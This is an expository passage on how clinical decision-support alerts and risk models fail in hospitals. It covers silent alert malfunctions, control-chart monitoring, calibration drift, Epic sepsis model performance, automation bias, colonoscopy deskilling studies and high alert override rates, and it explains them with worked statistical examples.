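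Another alert reminded staff to give patients a flu vaccine before discharge. An analyst switched it off by hand after each flu season and had to remember to switch it back on. It stayed off for the whole of the 2011–2012 and 2014–2015 seasons, and both times the analyst was on leave. Although someone was looking after this alert, it depended on that person remembering and being at work.

The third alert checked that a blood cancer clinic had recorded its patients' heights, which doctors need to calculate many chemotherapy doses. It was tied to a "department" in the record, an entry used mainly for billing and scheduling. When the hospital discontinued that entry, the alert stopped firing.

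The fourth malfunction produced too many alerts, and users still hadn't reported it. A reminder about antiplatelet drugs had been firing about 200 times a month. In October 2010, on the day someone edited it, the rate at least doubled. The edit should have reduced the firings, because it expanded the list of drugs that suppress the alert, and neither the researchers nor the pharmacy specialists could explain the rise. So users don't always report excess alerts. An extra 200 plausible reminders a month, spread across a hospital, are much easier to overlook than an obviously wrong one, such as a reminder to order a mammogram for a baby boy.

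At this rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would have a little over one confirmed malfunction a year. If all nine unexplained changes were also malfunctions, it would have nearly four. Kassakian and colleagues think several of the nine probably were. They couldn't confirm this because the software overwrites the old version of an alert when someone edits it, and some of the changes were five years old. They expect a change would be much easier to investigate soon after it happens.

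### How a control chart works

Few hospitals can have an expert look through hundreds of graphs every month. Kassakian and colleagues therefore tested whether control charts, a standard quality-control tool, could be used to screen the graphs first. A control chart shows the count for each week or month, a line at the average, and an upper and lower limit. A count outside the limits is a signal to investigate.

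For events that happen independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the count (its typical distance from the average) is about the square root of the average. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side. For an alert that averages 80 firings a month:

80 ± 3 × √80 = 80 ± 26.8, or about 53 to 107.

A working alert would fall outside these limits by chance in about 3 months out of 1,000, so a hospital with 200 such alerts would get a false signal roughly every other month. A fall to fewer than 10 firings, like that of the enoxaparin alert, is so far below the lower limit of 53 that the chart would flag it in the first full month. The deterioration alerts on the invented ward averaged 60 a month, so their lower limit is about 37, and a month with 36 would only just cross it.

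Slow declines are harder to catch. If an alert that averages 80 loses one firing a month, its expected count takes 27 months to reach the lower limit. To catch smaller or slower changes, Kassakian and colleagues added three more tests:

- two out of three consecutive counts more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side
- eight or more consecutive counts on the same side of the average
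- six or more counts that steadily rise or fall

These tests would usually detect the slow decline on the chart after about a year. The amiodarone alert might have taken longer because alert volumes at Brigham tended to grow over time, which can hide a decline.

On the Oregon charts, the added tests detected the fault in the enoxaparin alert, but the basic limits did not. One possible reason is that the researchers worked retrospectively, calculating a single average and pair of limits from each alert's whole history, including the bad months. A fault can then widen the limits that are supposed to detect it. A hospital avoids this by setting the limits while it knows an alert is working.

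The method also produces false signals, and it worked for only 154 of the 226 alerts because the rest had no stable period to serve as a baseline. Among those 154, Kassakian had marked 19 as suspicious by eye, and the charts flagged 18 of them. The charts also flagged 44 alerts that had looked normal to him, so only 29% of the flags matched his judgment.

These figures compare the charts with one expert's visual judgment, not with confirmed malfunctions. At most four of the 62 flagged alerts had a confirmed malfunction, so the share of flags that found a real fault may have been 6% or less. But the researchers didn't investigate the 44 extra alerts, and some of them may have been broken too. Sixty-two flagged alerts in five years is about one a month, which seems manageable, though some investigations would find no answer, as happened with nine of the original 21.

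### Sixty-eight cases from 14 sites

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger collection of 68 usable cases from 14 American sites, some of them the Brigham and Oregon cases described above. The researchers found the cases by interviewing staff at five organizations, inviting reports through professional mailing lists, and searching alert logs and the comments that users type when they override an alert. They sorted each case by its cause, how people discovered it, when it began and how it affected the alert.

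The most common cause, with 14 cases, was a mistake in building a well-designed alert, such as typing the wrong age limit. Flawed designs caused 11 cases. In 10 others, as with amiodarone, someone introduced a new code but nobody updated the alert. Defects in the record software caused another 10.

Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions, and reviews of data on when alerts fired found 17. In 33 cases the alert fired when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. The true share of silent failures is probably higher than in these counts, because users were the main source of reports and they mostly notice false alerts.

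A control chart would miss some of the faults in the collection. In 37 cases the alert had been wrong since the day it went live, so the fault would look normal on a chart of past firings. To catch such a fault, someone has to estimate independently how many patients should trigger the alert, or check a sample of patient charts. In 17 cases the alert fired at the right times but showed the wrong text, suggested the wrong action or slowed down the record system, and the count of firings might have looked normal.

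Counting how often an alert fires, however, works very well for detecting a sudden stop. One hospital sent its imaging orders to an outside service, which returned advice on whether each scan was appropriate. A fault in the connection blocked the advice for four days, and no one complained. Automated monitoring caught the failure because the alert had gone from more than 1,000 firings a day to none.

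Monitoring the data that goes into an alert can help detect partial failures. At one medical center, an alert suggested blood tests for patients on carbamazepine, a drug sold under several brand names. The center added a new brand, Equetro, to its drug list but not to the alert. The alert still fired for patients on the other brands, so it never stopped completely. An analyst found the problem by looking at prescriptions for the drugs listed in the alert. Orders for one older brand had suddenly dipped because doctors were switching to Equetro.

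### Eye drops and a Facebook ad

An alert can break even when nobody at the hospital edits anything. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases in which decision support failed to handle the way a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth, by injection or as eye drops. One alert suggested treatment for smokers who weren't taking a drug to help them quit. It identified those drugs by ingredient, including varenicline. In 2021 American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, the software automatically counted it as a treatment for smoking, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it. One of the researchers checked the alert after happening to see a Facebook ad for the spray.

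Few smokers use the spray, so the monthly count would hardly have changed and a control chart would have been little use. The same kind of mistake had a wider effect at several organizations whose alerts recommended beta-blockers for heart patients. Timolol eye drops, a glaucoma treatment, contain a beta-blocker, so patients who used them appeared to be taking the recommended drug already.

In three of the nine cases the researchers learned of the fault from users' comments, and in all three the alert was firing when it shouldn't. One clinician wrote "Cyclosporine is eye drops!" after getting an alert to monitor a drug level that matters only when the patient takes the drug by mouth or by injection. The researchers chose the nine cases from their own collection and their own organizations, so the cases illustrate that users notice wrong alerts more readily than missing ones, but can't measure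 the difference.

The published record is small. *A scoping review of rule-based clinical decision support malfunctions* (2024) searched three databases in April 2022 and found 28 articles describing 130 malfunctions. Thousands of hospitals use decision support, and a single hospital can have hundreds of alerts, so most malfunctions presumably go unpublished or unnoticed.

### Automated detection since then

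In 2018, Ray and colleagues tried six statistical methods on four alerts with known malfunctions, and all six methods detected the malfunctions, according to *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*. Finding a fault that researchers already know about is easier than finding a new one among hundreds of working alerts, where false signals take up staff time.

In *A two-phase framework leveraging user feedback and systemic validation*, Zhao, Wang and Afra (2025) combined user reports with systematic checks of the underlying databases at 14 Canadian acute care facilities over two years. They checked, among other things, whether data were complete and plausible and whether patterns matched across locations and over time. Comparing locations could reveal a fault present at one of them from the first day, which that site's own history would not show. The researchers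 found seven types of malfunction and an overall malfunction rate below 2%. More malfunctions occurred while facilities were installing or upgrading record systems.

Other recent work still relies heavily on people. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight malfunctions in a single alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The researchers monitored firing reports, but they traced the causes mainly through clinicians' feedback and chart reviews. Eight is a lot for one alert, but other alerts may malfunction about as often without anyone noticing, since most don't have a research team watching them.

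*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic. The team looked only at alerts that users had overridden and started with those that fired most often. This is a sensible way to find needless alerts, but an alert that had stopped firing would be at the bottom of the list or missing from it.

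A noisy failure can also get past a well-organized hospital, though it doesn't last as long as a silent one. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes a new interruptive alert that had gone through several committees at an organization with mature governance and advanced analytics. The alert fired 1,866 times in five days, and clinicians dismissed it 91% of the time. They complained that it disrupted their work and suspected a malfunction, and the organization removed it within ten days. A later review found gaps in testing and monitoring, and recommended spreading responsibility for monitoring more widely. Clinicians' complaints could make up for those gaps because the alert was interrupting them, which an alert that failed to fire would not have done.

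## How models and the checks on them deteriorate over time

Models can drift as patients, treatments and records change. The people who work with a model may also come to rely on it too much, get out of practice at working without it, or stop reviewing it. Researchers have followed some models through nine years of data, but they have measured much less about how the people change.

### How an unchanged model becomes less accurate

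Developers fit a risk model to data from past patients, so its predictions suit new patients only while they resemble the old ones. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes several ways this resemblance can be lost. A hospital may use a model developed on elderly patients for younger ones. A disease may become more common, as in an outbreak. Changes in clinical practice can also alter what a measurement means. For example, if doctors start ordering a blood test for everyone, instead of only for patients they are worried about, having had the test no longer suggests that a patient is in danger. A laboratory that switches to a new method may also get slightly higher results from the same blood.

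Suppose a hospital's sepsis score is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match what happens: of the patients with a predicted risk of 30%, 30% turn out to have sepsis. At this point 10% of all patients have sepsis. Then the share doubles to 20%, although patients with sepsis look the same on their charts as before, and so do patients without it. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of sepsis rise by the same factor:

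(0.20 / 0.80) ÷ (0.10 / 0.90) = 2.25

A predicted risk of 30% means odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 2.25 gives odds of 0.96, which is a risk of 49%.

| Risk the score predicts | Actual risk after sepsis becomes twice as common |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 60% | 77% |

The score still ranks patients in the right order, so a test of its ranking (its "discrimination") would not reveal the problem. But suppose the hospital considers a nurse visit worthwhile for patients with a risk of at least 30%, and sends a nurse to everyone whose predicted risk is that high. Patients whose actual risk is between 30% and 49% now get predictions of 16% to 30%, so they miss visits the hospital would consider worthwhile.

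Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, rises when a disease becomes more common. If a score flags half of the patients with sepsis and a tenth of the others, then among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis, it produces 140 alerts, of which 50 are correct (36%). If the number with sepsis rises to 200, it produces 180 alerts, of which 100 are correct (56%). An analyst who tracked only this number would think the model was getting better. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) reviewed monitoring methods in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* and found one case in which researchers tried to correct for this problem by dividing the positive predictive value by the share of patients with the disease. In the example, that ratio falls from 3.6 to 2.8, although the score flags the same proportions of sick and well patients as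 before. Interpreting either number therefore requires knowing how common the disease is.

Real models have lost calibration in this way. Guan and colleagues describe a study that tested seven acute kidney injury prediction models on nine years of data. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks became less accurate as the rate of kidney injury and its relationship to the models' inputs changed. Another team used 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland to test four models that predict death in the hospital. Over the two and a half years studied, the models remained useful for more than a year and then gradually declined. A third team found that five heart surgery risk models got worse on British data from 2012 to 2019.

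These studies applied models to stored records, so they show what happens when nobody updates a model, but not how long a working hospital would take to notice the decline. Performance doesn't always decline. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI performs after development, includes a study by Schinkel and colleagues that monitored a model in real time without showing its output to clinicians. The model's performance was stable even though the clinical setting changed.

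With language models, the vendor may also change the model itself. In a study cited by Guan and colleagues, researchers gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, the same radiology exam questions several months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. This doesn't prove the model had changed, because language models can answer the same question differently on the same day.

### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

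The pandemic changed hospitals' mix of patients within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
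|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, which removed many of the healthier patients, but this explains only part of the increase. Even if none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share from 9% to just 14%, and the number of alerts would have stayed the same. The number of alerts actually rose by 43% in the six weeks between the first and fifth rows. The remaining patients were sicker on average, and many had an infection that didn't exist when Epic developed the model.

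The University of Michigan, one of the four health systems, paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital's governance authority worked, but the warning that there were too many alerts came from nurses rather than a dashboard.

A control chart might have given an earlier warning. In the nine weeks up to and including the first case, the 24 hospitals together averaged about 921 alerts a day, and the weekly figures had a standard deviation of about 40. The upper limit would have been about 1,040, which the count barely crossed two weeks after the first case. The share of patients with an alert would have crossed its limit a week earlier. However, these figures are pooled, and a single hospital's numbers would vary more from week to week.

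Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were correct, so the study can't show that the model had become less accurate. Even correct alerts can be too many when nurses have no time to answer them. If the pandemic had instead caused the model to miss patients, the nurses would have had little to report, as with the silent malfunctions at Brigham.

### Why accuracy is hard to measure after rollout

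Software logs an alert as soon as it fires, but someone has to find out later whether the alert was right. If a model predicts death within a year, a full check of its predictions takes a year, and the hospital uses the model on new patients in the meantime. Some patients go elsewhere for care, so the hospital never learns what happened to them. In other cases, a specialist has to read the chart to decide whether the patient had the disease.

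Small numbers of alerts add to the delay. The invented ward with the deterioration score gets 60 alerts a month, of which 12 (20%) are usually correct. The standard deviation is √(60 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 3.1, so the lower control limit, three standard deviations below 12, is about 3. If the model got so much worse that only 10% of its alerts were correct, the ward would still see about 6 correct alerts a month, well within the limits. The analyst would need to pool about three months of alerts to have a better than even chance of noticing that the positive predictive value had halved.

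A useful alert also changes the outcome it predicted. Suppose a score flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would end up in intensive care without help. Nurses respond quickly and prevent 15 of those transfers. Only 25 of the 100 alerts then appear correct in the record, so the model looks less accurate because the nurses responded well. If they later begin to ignore the alerts, the figure rises back toward 40%, and the model appears to improve when care has actually become worse.

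Retraining the model on such records can do harm. Patients whom the nurses rescued appear in the data as never having been in danger, so the retrained model gives similar patients lower scores and may stop flagging the people whom the alerts helped most. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which such feedback made successful models seem to get worse. Monitoring that accounted for the feedback could avoid harmful retraining.

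Because outcomes are difficult to use, some hospitals and researchers instead monitor the model's inputs and outputs, such as the average age of patients or the share with high scores, which are available immediately. But Andersen and colleagues warn that the relationship between these measures and actual performance is "highly unpredictable". The size of a change in the inputs may not show how much it matters. Overall averages can also hide a problem. In one study of live monitoring that El Arab and colleagues reviewed, false positives from an imaging tool varied by scanner manufacturer.

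Few teams have tried these methods in practice. Andersen and colleagues found 39 sources on how to monitor clinical AI, all from 2019 or later. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine described a method that had been tested or used in clinical care. El Arab and colleagues used different criteria, searched up to February 2026, and included 18 studies, only a few of which followed a model in live use. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI health care tools registered with the FDA, the US medical device regulator.

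### When clinicians follow wrong advice

If a hospital can't easily measure a model's accuracy, it may hope that clinicians will catch bad outputs one at a time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output or the lack of one instead of checking for oneself, makes this less dependable.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the effect of wrong AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists each sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,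 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead the people checking it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Wrong advice from AI can mislead even doctors trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI were given six invented cases. All of them could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases, and that group reasoned significantly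 less accurately. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it doesn't show how much the course helped. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken, but this matters little because the researchers inserted the errors deliberately.

Experience may protect against AI errors more than the mammogram experiment suggests. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, radiology residents assessed breast images alongside an AI's estimate of cancer risk. They chose the right next step in 84.0% of 150 assessments when the estimate was correct and in 67.3% of another 150 when it was deliberately wrong. The decline was mostly among residents early in their training, and advanced residents did about as well either way.

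All of these were artificial tests in which no patient depended on the answer. Errors appeared in 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment and in half of the cases in the ChatGPT trial, far more than a hospital would expect from a good tool. The problem is also not specific to AI. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

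The best evidence from real care is encouraging. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with similar rates of false alarms. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which would include any that both the AI and the radiologists missed, were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). Some radiologists may still have deferred to the AI when it was wrong, but it was right often enough to outweigh this.

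Whether an AI helps a doctor on balance depends on the model staying accurate. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases when working alone, 95% when the AI is right, and 25% when the AI is wrong. With an AI that is right in 90% of cases, the doctor is right in 88% and gains from using it. If drift reduces the AI's accuracy to 70%, the doctor is right in only 74% and would do better without it, even though the doctor trusts it no more than before.

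These experiments don't show whether clinicians become more trusting over the years. Each one measured how people responded to a set of cases, not how their habits changed over months or years with the same tool. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which roughly imitates a tool that starts well but is a poor substitute for a year of working with one.

### Whether doctors lose skill

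Clinicians may also get worse at the work they do without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) brought this concern to wide attention. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the video. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

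Four centers in Poland introduced AI software for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. As part of a larger randomized trial, the software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each center after the introduction to allow time for the doctors to get used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

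In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy didn't change.

The centers didn't randomly assign doctors to have AI or not, so something else, such as workload, may have changed at the same time. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, and the centers used the freed capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The centers with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest declines, as one would expect if their early success was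 partly luck.

The results *with* AI are hard to reconcile with a simple loss of skill. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. Lost skill could explain this only if the loss was large enough to cancel out the software's help, whereas a change in patients or workload could explain both declines. After adjustment, however, the difference between the AI-assisted procedures and the earlier ones could have been due to chance, so this comparison is only a reason to doubt that lost skill explains the decline.

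Two other studies found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%, which was not significantly different from the starting rate.

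The Norwegian result does not rule out some loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies each in the last phase. They had also gained over a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a decline.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a study that followed 53 doctors in Japan over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve in procedures without AI, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring but noted that it came from a single center and that the research team included developers of the software.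 Three years of ordinary practice could also have improved the doctors' skills, whatever effect the software had.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in design might explain the disagreement. The doctors in their study used no AI in the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Perhaps doctors who expect the software's help on most days look less carefully on the days they don't have it, and recover once it is gone for good. If so, the risk for a hospital is greatest during a short outage, when staff used to the tool suddenly have to work without it.

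In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel wall. They think this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills staff need when the AI fails, and they recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI. Replying to the letters, three members of the Polish team said they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

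### Whether the reviews themselves lapse

Reviews of a tool are easiest to sustain around its launch, when the project has a team, a budget and senior staff's attention. Duke's committee for Sepsis Watch, for instance, met monthly during the initial rollout. After a tool's launch, responsibility for reviews passes to people with other duties, and eventually to people who weren't there at the start.

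Staff turnover can end a review without anyone deciding to end it. If one analyst in five leaves each year, about half of the tools that depend on a single analyst will have lost that person within three years (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49). The successor may inherit the software without knowing why the team chose a threshold of 65 or which test alerts to leave out of the count. Hospitals don't always have a complete written record, as the researchers at Brigham discovered.

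The evidence that this happens is mostly individual cases. The closest thing to a repeated measurement is a five-year study of a flu vaccine reminder in Oregon, which stayed off for two seasons while its analyst was on leave. Nobody has counted how many reviews a team misses when its engineers keep leaving for better-paid jobs.

Hospitals reported more testing in 2024 than in 2023, so the national survey doesn't show a general decline in testing. But the survey doesn't track individual models over time. A hospital that tests new models each year and never retests old ones could give the same answer every time.

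El Arab and colleagues found that hospitals differed greatly in how much monitoring they did, and that staffing, contracts and access to linked data limited what they could do. Because these findings compare hospitals with one another, they don't show whether the same hospital checks a model less often, or less carefully, in the model's fourth year of use than in its first. The review also covered only AI and left out hospitals' internal reports, where missed checks would most likely be recorded.

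Measuring how the checks deteriorate would be easier than measuring model drift, because nobody would have to wait for patients' outcomes. A hospital could list its tools and when each was due for review, then look up whether each review took place, who did it and whether it led to any changes. Comparing tools in their first year with tools in their fourth would give a first estimate, although the older tools may also have started with weaker review plans. Following the same tools from launch would avoid that problem.

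## Why clinicians override most alerts

Even an alert that works as designed helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, and clinicians override, or dismiss, most of the alerts they see. A doctor is right to override a penicillin allergy warning if the recorded allergy was really an upset stomach. But if the allergy is real, overriding the warning can kill the patient, and both overrides look the same in the log.

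Override rates are usually high. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a range of 49% to 96% from earlier research. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million medication alerts. Inpatient orders there produced more than three alerts per drug.

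The rate also depends on what counts as an override. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) used software logs from the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul and found that doctors overrode 63.8% of 102,887 medication alerts. For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) read the patient records behind 382 alerts from the same department. The log counted 182 of these alerts as accepted, but doctors had actually overridden at least 155 of them, often by withdrawing the order and entering it again within 48 hours. Counting those cases as overrides brings the rate in the sample to 92.9%.

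### Eleven alerts at the Mayo Clinic

Al Wahsh and colleagues counted 51.1 million alert events in the Mayo Clinic's records for January to June 2023. Nearly 93% were passive or never appeared on a screen. The other 3.7 million, from about 1,500 distinct alerts, interrupted somebody's work.

Eleven of those alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode these 11 about 95% of the time and the rest about 75% of the time. On these figures, removing all 11 would prevent more than 40% of the interruptions but lower the overall override rate only from about 84% to 75%, so a hospital that judged the cleanup by that rate would think it had achieved little. The analysis left out warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies, which were the subject of much of the older research.

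A panel of Mayo's own experts reviewed the most overridden alerts and suggested why staff dismissed them.

| Alert at Mayo | Times it fired in six months | Override rate | The panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home medications not verified | 303,166 | 99% | Fires if a physician starts before the pharmacist has finished |
| Emergency department not on the treatment team | 169,922 | 97% | Fires by accident when an outpatient clinician opens the record |
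| Suicidal thoughts | 141,431 | 98% | Relies on the patient's list of past and current problems, not the reason for admission |
| Early screening for discharge needs | 120,552 | 86% | Compliance rules require it |
| Blood transfusion record incomplete | 117,186 | 96% | Asks for documentation that staff can't complete at that point |

Clinicians overrode the first alert alone about 1,650 times a day. The alert has a sensible purpose, since errors in the list of home medications can lead to a wrong prescription. But a physician who sees it before the pharmacist has finished with the list can do nothing useful except dismiss it.

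Al Wahsh and colleagues estimate that around half of the interruptions came from alerts with a regulatory or compliance purpose. They attribute this to the clinic's many oversight bodies, whose rules can overlap or conflict. These alerts are hard to remove because a hospital may need them to show that it prompted its staff, even if the staff didn't find the prompts useful.

### An alert for the wrong people

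One of the 11 alerts warned that a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. It was rare until April 2023, when it suddenly began firing far more often, mostly at one site. It came to account for almost 10% of the overrides.

Infection control staff originally wanted the alert to list patients for them to follow up. Somebody later modified it to interrupt bedside nurses and doctors as well. Around the time of the spike, Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19 and told staff to wear masks only around high-risk patients, such as those with weak immune systems. Analysts found no error in the alert's logic and no change to it during the study period.

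Nurses at the site where most of the overrides occurred felt that checking isolation precautions was infection control's job. The policy behind the alert had also just changed. Many of the nurses were new because of high staff turnover, and their patients and infection rules were more complicated than those elsewhere in the organization.

Al Wahsh and colleagues showed the graph to the expert panel of more than 30 people, including physicians, nurses, pharmacists, managers and analysts, but the members were unfamiliar with the alert. The researchers had to meet separately with technical staff and people from the affected site to learn why the alert existed and why nurses dismissed it. They recommended sending it silently to infection control administrators only, but published no figures on whether this helped.

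Mayo already had a decision support committee, dashboards and a rule that whoever proposed an alert must report on its value within three months. After that, it was unclear who on the clinical side was responsible for keeping the alert useful. The researchers concluded that each alert needs an "ongoing operational owner" after launch. An owner in infection control might have foreseen that a new masking policy would affect the isolation alert, whereas the executives' dashboards could show only that overrides were rising.

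### Why most sepsis alerts are false

Better design would have prevented many of Mayo's overrides. Another problem is that when an alert predicts a rare event, even a fairly selective model produces far more false alarms than correct alerts.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. The departments used the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which showed doctors and nurses an interruptive alert when a patient's score reached 6. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and the patient developed sepsis within six hours in 550 of them. The positive predictive value was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each correct one.

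For every 1,000 visits, about 26 patients had sepsis by the six-hour count and 974 did not. The model flagged about 4 of the 26 (a sensitivity of 14.7%) and about 45 of the 974. It correctly raised no alert for more than 95% of the patients without sepsis, but that group was so large that false alerts still far outnumbered correct ones. Even if the model had caught all 26 cases with no extra false alarms, only a little over a third of its alerts would have been correct.

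The six-hour limit understates the alerts' accuracy. Another 1,703 of the "false" alerts were for patients who had sepsis at some other point in their stay. Counting those as correct raises the positive predictive value to 31.4%. But half of the septic patients with an alert already had sepsis when it came, and the median warning time was zero. A doctor who was already treating the patient had good reason to dismiss the alert. The model also gave no alert for 3,180 patients with sepsis.

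One likely reason the alerts came late is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its predictions partly reflected infections that doctors already suspected. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes research in which the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment started.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The threshold at each system was set so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version at the same sensitivity. Median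 warning times ranged from about 2 to 10 hours.

The new model is roughly twice as precise as the old one, but 74% to 87% of the patients it flags still don't develop sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or miss far too many patients. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

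### Two ways to score the same model

These results for the second version count each patient once, but the model recalculates a patient's score every 15 minutes and can trigger many alerts. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately, sepsis followed within 12 hours for only 3% to 5% of scores above the threshold. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 of these high scores to find one such case.

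Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an even bigger gap in 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals, where the second version was running without showing its scores to clinicians. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave 6 false alerts for each correct one when scored by patient, but had an AUC of 0.62 and gave 24 false alerts for each correct one when scored by prediction.

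For example, suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold four times: on the day she arrives, two days later, and then 10 hours and 3 hours before sepsis begins. If evaluators count patients, she is one success, but if they count predictions and require sepsis to begin within eight hours, three of her four alerts are false.

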